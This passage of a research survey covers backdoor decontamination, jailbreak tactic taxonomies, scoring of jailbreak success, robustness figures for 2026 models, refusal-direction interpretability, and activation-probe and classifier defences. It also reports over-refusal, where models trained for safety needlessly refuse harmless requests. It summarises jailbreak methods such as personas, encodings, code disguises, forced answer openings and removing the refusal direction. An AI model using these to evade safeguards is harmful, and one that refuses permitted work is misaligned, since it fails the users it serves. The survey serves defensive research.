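Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a similar procedure on an agent that uses tools, without assuming that the defender knows the attacker's aim. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then reduced the original attack's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. Training it instead to recognise the new trigger and refuse achieved this reduction in 14 of 18.

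These results are encouraging, but the second step has been tested far less than the first, and only on one model with 8 billion weights. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a cleaned model, even though it behaved normally. These traces matter because the backdoor in the pirate experiment returned after further training, though nobody has shown whether the same would happen here.

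### The TrojAI verdict

The broadest assessment comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began testing detectors on image classifiers, language models and other systems in 2020. In its final report, Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has similar clean models for comparison. In large models, the signs of a backdoor become too faint for this method to detect. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the test models grew, although it takes much more computation. Detectors built for one kind of system rarely worked on another without a lot of extra work.

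They say that existing methods for removing backdoors can reduce the threat but can't assure a defender that a model is clean. They are most pessimistic about large language models, where they consider traditional detection methods obsolete because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

The Microsoft scanner, published less than two weeks after the report, shows that the report's verdict is too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases, at least in models of up to 14 billion weights. The verdict still seems right for triggers based on meaning. Comparing activations is the most promising method for finding these, but its results so far come from small models and a test set built partly with the answers in mind.

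TrojAI studied only finished models and left the search for poisoned training data to others. Data screening has limits too. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found that training data that had passed safety screening still made a model misaligned. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining several safeguards, including checks on where data and models come from, tests before release, and monitoring during use.

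## How jailbreak tactics are collected and classified

Researchers study jailbreaks through the prompts, because examining a model's weights can't reveal them. Users have written thousands of jailbreak prompts, but many reuse the same tactics, such as role play or an odd format. With a tactic framework, researchers separate each prompt into a plain request and the tactics added to it. They can then count how often each tactic occurs, combine tactics in new ways and find out which combinations a model handles badly.

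The main example is WildTeaming, a method described in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities. Earlier researchers had mostly hired people to attack models or written programs that search for a working prompt. The WildTeaming researchers started from messages that chatbot users had written without being asked to jailbreak the model.

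### Finding tactics in chat logs

The team took two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and selected single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. They gave the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 that produced a harmful answer.

The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics. They then had GPT-4 extract the plain request from every prompt in the set, mark any tactics on the list, and define any new ones. This produced 105,438 instances of tactics, or about six per prompt. GPT-4 often described the same tactic in different words, so the team grouped definitions with similar meanings into 5,688 clusters. The most common clusters involve style, sentence structure, formatting, genre, and the context in which the user places the request.

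User prompts contained 6.3 jailbreak tactics on average. Prompts from PAIR, an automated method in which one language model keeps revising its attempts to get past another, contained 4.6. Prompts in HH-RLHF, a public dataset for safety training, contained only 1.8, so training on such data gives a model little exposure to disguised requests.

The team also says that user prompts contain the richest set of distinct tactics, but this is partly because they analysed 16,854 user prompts and only 400 from PAIR. A collection of 666 ready-made jailbreak templates produced 510 clusters and averaged 6.6 tactics per prompt, slightly more than the chat logs.

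### How many tactics there are

The count of 5,688 clusters depends on the team's choice of threshold, which was 0.75 on a numerical measure of how close two definitions are in meaning. A different threshold would have given more or fewer clusters from the same prompts, and there is no natural value to choose.

The tactics found also depend on which prompts the team kept. If the moderation tool missed both a prompt and its answer, the conversation never entered the sample. The test on Tulu2-7B removed prompts that the model refused, and probably also some that it was too weak to understand. It may have kept some harmful requests that used no jailbreak tactic, because the model answered them. The team used only single-turn conversations, so they couldn't find tactics that develop over several messages.

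The two chat logs give a rough idea of how much is missing. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, but together they contain 5,688, so only about 741 appear in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations: they catch and mark some animals, catch a second batch and count how many already have marks. The same calculation gives

N ≈ (2,526 × 3,903) / 741 ≈ 13,300

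The figure of 13,300 tactics assumes that every tactic is equally likely to turn up, which is certainly false, and that the clusters for each log are comparable. GPT-4's one-off descriptions also inflate it. It is therefore not a serious estimate of the number of tactics, but the small overlap between the two logs suggests that a third chat log would have added many more clusters.

### Combining tactics

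In the second stage, the team drew several tactics at random and had a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two classifiers then discarded rewrites that had drifted off topic or become harmless. Testing every combination would be impossible, since 5,688 clusters allow about 16 million pairs alone.

The researchers tested WildTeaming on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. They counted a request as a success if the method found at least one prompt that worked. By this measure, WildTeaming was about as good as PAIR. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% of requests and PAIR on 78.6%. Against the open model Vicuna-7B, the rates were 93.1% for WildTeaming and 94.3% for PAIR.

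The larger difference was in variety. The team measured it with an average over one to five successes:

V = (1/5) · (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅)

Here Sᵢ is the share of requests for which the method finds at least i clearly different working prompts in 30 tries. A method that always finds one working prompt but never a second has a V of 20%. AutoDAN, an older method, came close to this on Vicuna-7B, with an ordinary success rate of 89.3% and a V of 19.4%. PAIR had a V of 59.5% on Vicuna-7B and 44.9% on GPT-4, while WildTeaming had 88.1% and 60.1%.

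Variety matters to a developer because training a model to refuse one working prompt may leave it vulnerable to the others. However, the comparison favours WildTeaming, which is designed to draw new tactics, while PAIR refines its earlier attempts. The paper's headline claim of up to 4.6 times as many distinct successes is a best case. On V, WildTeaming never scored more than about 1.5 times as high as PAIR.

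### Safety training with harmless look-alikes

The team then used the tactics to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses. About half are harmful requests paired with refusals, of which 50,050 are stated plainly and 82,728 are disguised with the tactics. The rest are harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. Of these, 50,050 are plain questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to avoid bacteria when making sushi, and 78,706 are requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

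If the training data contained only harmful requests, a model could do well by refusing anything that looked strange. The look-alikes make that strategy costly, so the model has to learn whether the request itself is harmful. (Clean examples do similar work for an attacker who plants a backdoor.)

To test the dataset, the team trained Llama-2-7B on 300,000 general instructions, with or without examples from WildJailbreak. The table shows how often (in per cent) the resulting models complied with three kinds of harmful prompt, and how often they refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

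| Safety data added | Complied: plain requests | Complied: WildTeaming jailbreaks | Complied: older jailbreak templates | Refused: harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

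The model trained on harmful prompts alone complied with just 0.2% of the WildTeaming jailbreaks, the lowest rate among the models compared, but it also refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes. Training on plain prompts barely helped against jailbreaks, and the model trained on jailbreak-style prompts still answered a fifth of plain harmful requests.

The 1.7% for the full dataset makes the model look better than it is, because the team made those test prompts the same way as the training data. The 14.0% on older templates is a better guide to how the model would handle jailbreaks from other sources. The model's general ability hardly changed. The team also found that 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but a consistently good balance took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples.

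The models were small, and the team acknowledges that their synthetic prompts don't fully resemble what users write. They add that some requests are harmful only in context, so no amount of training on prompts will let the model recognise them by itself.

### Sorting by weakness, conversation or intention

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. This helps explain why a prompt works, whereas a list of tactics only describes what the prompt contains. The four classes are competing objectives, where helpfulness conflicts with safety; mismatched generalisation, where safety training never covered that kind of input; lack of robustness, where small changes to a prompt can overturn a refusal; and mixtures of these.

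This classification is more useful to a developer choosing a remedy, because a gap in coverage and a conflict between goals call for different training data. But the class is a hypothesis about the model, and nobody can determine it from the prompt. Peláez-González and colleagues say the reasons for these failures are still poorly understood. The difference between the second and third classes also looks like a matter of degree, because the researchers attribute one to missing training examples and the other to too few.

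Some tactics are spread over a conversation. In a common one, the user reveals the real aim gradually, so no single message contains the whole tactic. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers chatted with defended models and labeled each successful jailbreak with its dominant tactic. The list of tactics came from dozens of commercial red-teaming projects, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The published dataset has 537 conversations containing 2,912 prompts. About 92% of the successes on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, so WildTeaming's selection would have excluded them.

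Giving each jailbreak one label makes the tactics easy to compare but hides combinations of tactics. One of the tactics that succeeded against every defence was labelled "direct request". If the label means what it appears to mean, some of the successful jailbreaks did not disguise the request and were ordinary failures of safety training.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models for work or fun, asking what they were trying to do. They sorted the answers into five families: manipulating the language of the prompt, rhetoric, imagined worlds, fiction and "stratagems". These contain 12 strategies and 35 techniques. One stratagem is to keep asking for a new response until a good one appears. This leaves no trace in the prompt, so researchers who study only prompts will miss it.

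In roughly the two months after ChatGPT's release, Inie and colleagues interviewed people who shared their results openly and said they meant no harm. Criminals may work differently. Inie and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, and they expect individual techniques to go out of date sooner than the broader strategies. By the 28th interview they were hearing little that was new, while new clusters were still appearing in the chat logs. The two approaches differ mostly in how finely they divide tactics. Four classes, 12 strategies and 5,688 clusters can all be reasonable counts, so a claim that a model resists "most known tactics" is hard to interpret without the list.

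### Judging success

The simplest way to score a jailbreak is to check whether the model refused. This is unreliable because a model may refuse and then comply, and WildTeaming found such contradictory responses in an existing training set. A model may also agree to help and then write nothing useful. HarmBench therefore uses a language model as a classifier, which reads the plain request and the response and decides whether the response provides what was requested. Li, Han and colleagues were stricter with their human jailbreaks, counting one as a success only if the tester, a second person and GPT-4o all accepted it.

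Even with a perfect judge, the result depends on the number of attempts. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed described users who regenerate a response 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and call the model 12% toxic. A researcher who counts a request as broken after a single success would report 100% for the same data. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

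1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless responses as harmful, a model that never responds harmfully will still fail 39% of 100-attempt tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to its models, raises this problem and says that both the model and the grader must remain reliable when attackers get many tries.

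Success rates also depend on the attacker. Li, Han and colleagues broke a defence called Cygnet on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. Up to three people worked on each request, for up to 30 minutes each, and could hold a conversation with the model. The automated attacks used single prompts, and the developers had run them in a different setup. Li, Han and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two figures directly.

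Their results on three other defences are better evidence, because they ran the automated attacks themselves. People's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated methods combined. This still doesn't show how much of the advantage came from longer conversations and how much from human skill, since every tester could use more than one turn.

A success rate also doesn't show how serious each success is. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious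 software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same output would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it. The scale reflects practical risk better than a success rate does, but applying it takes expert judgement, and a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in low scores.

In June 2026, Anthropic disputed a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that some of the published outputs came from elsewhere and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public, SecurityWeek reported. A scoring rule that only checks for refusals could still count those remaining outputs as successes. Within days Anthropic disabled the model, citing a US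 export-control directive. The bug-bounty firm 0DIN names the viral jailbreak as the immediate cause. Anthropic has since made the model available again.

### Robustness figures in 2026

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, the company's fixed sets of jailbreaks use prompts that other models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models were therefore bound to do badly. If the 59% comes from similar prompts, the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

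Astra's own results are more convincing because half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, and because Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI ran these tests without the public product's classifiers and other safeguards, so they measure only one layer of its defences.

Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't improve with every release. The GPT-5.6 models in the August update performed about as well as their recent predecessors on multi-turn jailbreaks, and OpenAI called those results "directional rather than definitive". It also warned against comparing safety scores across system cards, because its policies, datasets and graders change.

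Anthropic has reported its jailbreak results by severity. It says it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, but this does not show how many less serious ones exist. The model's cybersecurity classifiers block some harmless work because Anthropic set them to be cautious, though they block it less often than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch.

0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against three of Anthropic's models. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum, because Anthropic disabled the model before 0DIN finished testing. New models also tend to do better against a catalogue of old jailbreaks, which their developers may have trained them to resist.

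Models from different companies vary more than these figures suggest. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), published in January, covers both standard safety benchmarks and jailbreaks. The models did well on the standard benchmarks, but under the report's worst-case jailbreak measure, GPT-5.2 stayed safe in 82% of cases, Doubao 1.8 in 12% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 4%. Newer models have since overtaken all three, but the results show that a model can handle plain harmful requests well and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

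The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to UKTN (2025), the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests since November 2023, found that this time rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced that even the best-defended systems were still vulnerable to universal jailbreaks. Its experts later found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed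 these jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find similar ones with further testing.

A model can refuse more than 90% of a fixed set of jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to a universal one. The refusal rate is an average over existing prompts, whereas the institute's experts search until they find a new prompt that works. The time and skill this search takes are probably more relevant when assessing the risk from a determined attacker, but the refusal rate is more informative when assessing the risk from the many users who copy jailbreaks from the internet.

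## Why a prompt can overcome safety training

Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so a jailbreak doesn't have to supply a missing ability. It only has to keep the refusal from happening. (The language-switching triggers in Gaperon likewise used attention heads that the model already had.)

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, that much later work starts from. They tried about 30 ways of wording a request on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and read the answers themselves. Their main test used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with one of these and Claude with none.

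### Competing objectives

A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These usually don't conflict, but a jailbreak can make them conflict by demanding a form of answer that is harmless in itself and leaves little room for a refusal. Wei and colleagues think the model follows the demand because its training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. They think a refusal then becomes unlikely once the answer has begun in a willing tone, because ordinary text rarely reverses itself like that.

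To check this, they changed the wording of a tactic but kept its structure. Instructions that steered GPT-4 away from typical refusals produced harmful answers to eight of the 32 requests, and the same instructions with their meaning reversed produced none. A tactic that fixed how the answer should open worked on seven requests, but on only two when the researchers substituted a neutral opening. The second difference could be chance, but it is in the same direction as the first. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a related effect in multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, where requiring a letter as the answer weakens refusal.

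Part of the conflict comes from the training method. The version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that Wei and colleagues discuss maximises, roughly,

reward − β · (distance from the earlier model) + γ · (fit to pretraining text)

where β and γ are constants. The last two terms keep the model fluent and stop it from drifting too far. They also mean that a refusal has a cost wherever the earlier model would have found it very improbable, even if the reward favours it.

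### Abilities that reach further than safety training

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested this with requests in a common text encoding. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them, Claude with 38%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 3%. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was more capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to another 91% of the requests and also failed on a harmless one in the same encoding, so its low compliance rate was evidently due to its inability to read the text, not its safety training.

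In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern within one model family. A jailbreak that disguises a request as a programming task succeeded 35% of the time on the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 69% of the time on the version with 70 billion.

The strongest prompts in the 2023 study exploited both weaknesses at once, and one of them worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. Each of the 32 requests succeeded with at least one of 28 methods on both GPT-4 and Claude, though each had many chances to succeed. The researchers also tested 317 requests they had not seen while designing their prompts. At least one of the three best methods worked on 96% of these for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

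### Larger models and more safety data

If the cause is competing objectives, neither a larger model nor more examples of refusals will remove the conflict, because it comes from what training rewards. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to build human values into pretraining. If the cause is gaps in the safety data, adding more should help with the kinds of input it covers, but each more capable model will understand new kinds that the data doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity.

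Claude v1.3 shows the limits of narrow training. Its developers had apparently trained it against harmful role play, and it refused every role-play jailbreak in the study. But it also refused a harmless request in the same format, and the other jailbreak methods still worked.

Chua and colleagues ran a cleaner test, giving two models ordinary refusal training on a public set of harmful prompts mixed with harmless conversations. Averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, the success rate fell from 43% to 16% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 26% on Qwen-2.5-7B. But the success rate of the jailbreak disguised as a programming task rose from 35% to 46% on Llama and from 42% to 51% on Qwen, so the training evidently didn't carry over to requests in code. The training also increased needless refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 11% to 24% on Llama and from 9% to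 34% on Qwen.

Broader training data can reduce both problems, as WildTeaming's mixture of disguised harmful requests and harmless look-alikes did. Simple encodings may also be much less effective now. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried three simple disguises on five open models with 2 to 14 billion weights and got harmful answers only 1.3% of the time. They didn't establish whether the models had learned to refuse such requests or just couldn't decode them.

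Wei and colleagues were right that scale and data don't guarantee safety, but their argument doesn't show that more data is useless. Refusal rates on fixed sets of jailbreaks have improved greatly since 2023, which suggests that more data helps a lot. Gaps still seem to remain, since experts continue to find universal jailbreaks.

### The refusal direction

Wei and colleagues could only study the models' answers. Researchers with access to the weights can look for the refusal itself. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions:

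r = (1/|H|) · Σ h(x) − (1/|B|) · Σ h(x)

The first sum is over a set H of harmful prompts, and the second is over a set B of harmless ones. The sets contain |H| and |B| prompts, and h(x) is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two sets have in common and leaves r, the refusal direction.

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, erasing this one direction in the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Coalson and Hong repeated the removal on four models, and compliance with harmful requests without a jailbreak rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. They also tested six kinds of jailbreak and found that all of them weakened the direction, by up to 83%. Jailbreak prompts therefore seemed to have a similar effect to editing the activations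 directly.

This is strong evidence that the direction can control refusal, but weaker evidence that nothing else does, because researchers choose the layer and position where the direction has the largest effect. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety in many languages, summarises two complications from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, any of which could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found a separate direction for harmfulness. They measured it at the end of the user's instruction, while the refusal direction appears just after the instruction. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse.

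### Recognising harm without refusing

Chua and colleagues compared types of jailbreak by measuring how strongly successful prompts activated each of the two directions in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Jailbreak type | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
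| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |

The persona result fits competing objectives, since the model represents the request as harmful but another objective outweighs safety. The code result fits mismatched generalisation, since the model's internal representation of the request is similar to that of a harmless one. This match is only an interpretation, but it links both explanations to something measurable.

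The rewriting result is harder to explain because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. That shouldn't happen if a single direction determines whether the model refuses, and it contradicts the paper's own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Coalson and Hong found that the same method weakened the direction, but they averaged over all layers and used other models. The answer may depend on which layers are measured, because in Llama the harm and refusal directions nearly coincide in the middle layers and separate only in later ones.

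In persona and rewriting jailbreaks, both signals returned strongly once the model was writing the harmful answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises what it is producing. This may overstate the finding, because a direction that separates harmful from harmless text might reflect only the text's content. Either way, the signals return too late to stop the answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that refusals usually start within the first 20 tokens and that safety training mostly affects those early tokens. A model that gets past them without refusing tends to continue the answer, as the competing-objectives account would predict.

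The remedy Chua and colleagues propose is to train the two signals to appear together. On harmful prompts, their method adds a penalty

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and m is the level that each should reach. On harmless prompts, a similar penalty discourages both signals. The method applies these penalties to the prompt and to the start of the answer, so that harm the model notices late can still lead to a refusal.

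The average success rate of the same four kinds of jailbreak fell from 43% to 9% on Llama and from 63% to 13% on Qwen. Needless refusals on XSTest also fell, to about 3% on both models. An earlier method called RepBend cut jailbreak success on Qwen to 2%, but the model then refused every harmless prompt in both tests of needless refusal, a flaw that jailbreak success rates alone would not show.

The coupling can't strengthen a signal that is barely present. Requests disguised as code still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues didn't test the method against attackers who know how it works. They found that someone with access to the weights could undo it with a little further training.

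### Suppressed safety features

Most methods for looking inside a model examine what is active. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked at features that should have been active and weren't. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe how an MLP turns its input into its output. On any one prompt, about 99% of the features are inactive. Some have nothing to respond to, but others would respond if different features weren't holding them down. Swain and Dutta measure this suppression as

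γ_f = Σ |w_sf| · a_s

where the sum runs over the active features s that inhibit feature f, w_sf is the strength of the connection and a_s is the average activation of s.

Researchers picked 50 candidate safety features in each of five small models and switched them off one at a time. For between 78% and 100% of the candidates, this turned at least one refusal into compliance. One changed refusal is a low bar, since some refusals are probably borderline, but switching off the most influential feature produced compliance in 82.5% of trials.

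Next, the researchers compared refused requests with rewritten versions that succeeded. Among 30 features in three models, activation fell in 20, and suppression had increased in 19 of those. In one case, suppression quadrupled and activation dropped by 80%. To test for cause and effect, they strengthened the suppressing features without changing the prompt. At the highest strength, 29% of refusals changed to compliance, compared with 5% when they strengthened random features.

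A fictional frame may work because the features that represent the story inhibit those that would have led to a refusal, without any harmful feature having to become active. But restoring a single suppressed feature rarely brought the refusal back. A refusal seems to need several features together, so losing even one can prevent it.

Jailbreaks did not always suppress the most influential feature. In Gemma-3-4B, the feature behind the 82.5% figure became 16% more active under the jailbreak. Two of the five models were base models without safety training, so their refusals may have a different origin.

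### How much a single direction explains

The single-direction picture describes a weak point well, since removing one direction disables refusal in many models. But it is too simple to describe how refusal works. It can't explain why a model complies while its refusal signal is present, or why restoring one feature fails to restore the refusal.

The refusal direction also works poorly as a detector of harmful prompts on some data. Swain and Dutta used it to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones that the model had refused. It reached an AUC of 0.55 on one model and 0.45 on another, about as good as guessing. Their prompts came from WildJailbreak, which makes this a hard test because its harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Still, a direction can evidently switch refusal on and off without being a good measure of whether a request is harmful.

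Coalson and Hong reconcile the two sides by distinguishing complexity from redundancy. Many features may contribute to a refusal, but if the model stops refusing when one of them fails, the others provide no backup. They call such a system "fail-open", like an electric lock that releases when the power goes out.

### Several independent refusal mechanisms

One way to add a backup is to train the model to refuse while part of its refusal mechanism is missing. Xie and colleagues do this by removing the refusal direction at random layers and token positions during training. They report that this lowers attack success by about 95%.

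Coalson and Hong go further and train several mechanisms in sequence. In each round, their method finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it together with all the directions from earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The quantity to minimise is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; r₁, …, r_k removed) + λ · D

where x is a harmful prompt, the yₜ are the tokens of a refusal and r₁ to r_k are the directions found so far. D measures how far the model's answers to harmless prompts have moved from the original's, and λ sets how much this counts. Since the old directions are unavailable, the model has to find another way to refuse.

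After ten rounds, average attack success across five models and six kinds of jailbreak fell from 28% to 1.6%. The best competing defence, latent adversarial training, reached 2.1%, and the difference could be due to chance. The new training had a clearer advantage in avoiding needless refusals. Its models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests on average, compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training.

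However, the training reduced average compliance on the XSTest questions from 92% to 80%, with most of the loss coming from two of the five models. The true drop may be larger, because the training data included other XSTest questions. In the same comparison, compliance was lower with Xie and colleagues' method, at about 60%. On a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, their method stopped slightly more jailbreaks than Coalson and Hong's, but the model answered only 38% of the XSTest questions, compared with all of them under Coalson and Hong's method.

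Three of the six jailbreak methods adapted their prompts to each defended model. None of these succeeded more than 4% of the time on the original five models, but one reached 10% on Granite-4.1-8B. Adapted prompts are a much better test than old ones, although these methods didn't specifically target the new refusal mechanisms. The highest success rate, 21.5% on Gemma2-9B, came from a method that doesn't adapt its prompts.

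The internal tests were mostly encouraging. Removing all ten directions from the trained Llama3-8B raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. In a version trained by removing only the latest direction in each round, compliance rose to 97%. But removing a single direction that the researchers computed afresh on a finished Llama3-8B raised compliance to 17%, so the ten directions weren't the model's only weak points. The last five were barely active on any prompts, so it is unclear what the later rounds added.

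The gaps were larger in two further tests. When testers controlled the opening of the model's answer, average attack success fell from 50% to 22%, but on Llama3-8B it stayed above 80%. When they could make thousands of attempts per request, success fell from 98% to 14% on one model and from 82% to 12% on another. Coalson and Hong did not test models that reason before answering, which may refuse differently.

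### Monitoring activations

If harm becomes visible while the model is writing, a developer can watch for it and stop the answer, whether or not the model would have refused. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a monitor for Anthropic's Claude models. It is a linear probe that reads the activations of every layer at each token:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

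Here ψ is the list of activations, W and b are constants learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to score each token. A harmful conversation may begin innocently, and a simple training method would teach the probe to flag the innocent part too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. Training then penalizes the probe only slightly for low scores on a harmless beginning, but heavily for a high-scoring false alarm. They also average the score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd one doesn't block an answer.

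The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. In an example based on open models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. On roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe missed about 1.4%, close to the result for a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

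A probe also partly achieves safety-capability parity. A separate, weaker model may fail to interpret a disguised request, but the probe reads the activations of the model that has to interpret it.

However, those 7,000 exchanges were recorded, and none was designed to evade the probe. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found that an activation monitor with a reported attack success rate of 0% failed against attacks aimed at it. Their own monitor, which compares several layers, limited the success rate of such attacks to 7%.

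### Separate classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier outside the model doesn't rely on the model to refuse. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, so it could miss harmful answers that look innocent without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a classifier that reads both together. To save computation, they added a first check by a classifier that needs less of it, and in the final version the probe replaced that classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block the answer.

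Testers tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, a strategy counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
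|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so, because the last row is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier system's rate, the testers would have expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and they would have found one or none roughly one time in nine. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none of them found a strategy that worked on all eight questions.

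The final system needlessly refuses no more than 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for its earlier classifiers, but the improvement is smaller than this suggests. In their own comparison, the earlier system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. In tests of two jailbreaks that worked against the earlier system, Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that a more careful attacker could lose less accuracy.

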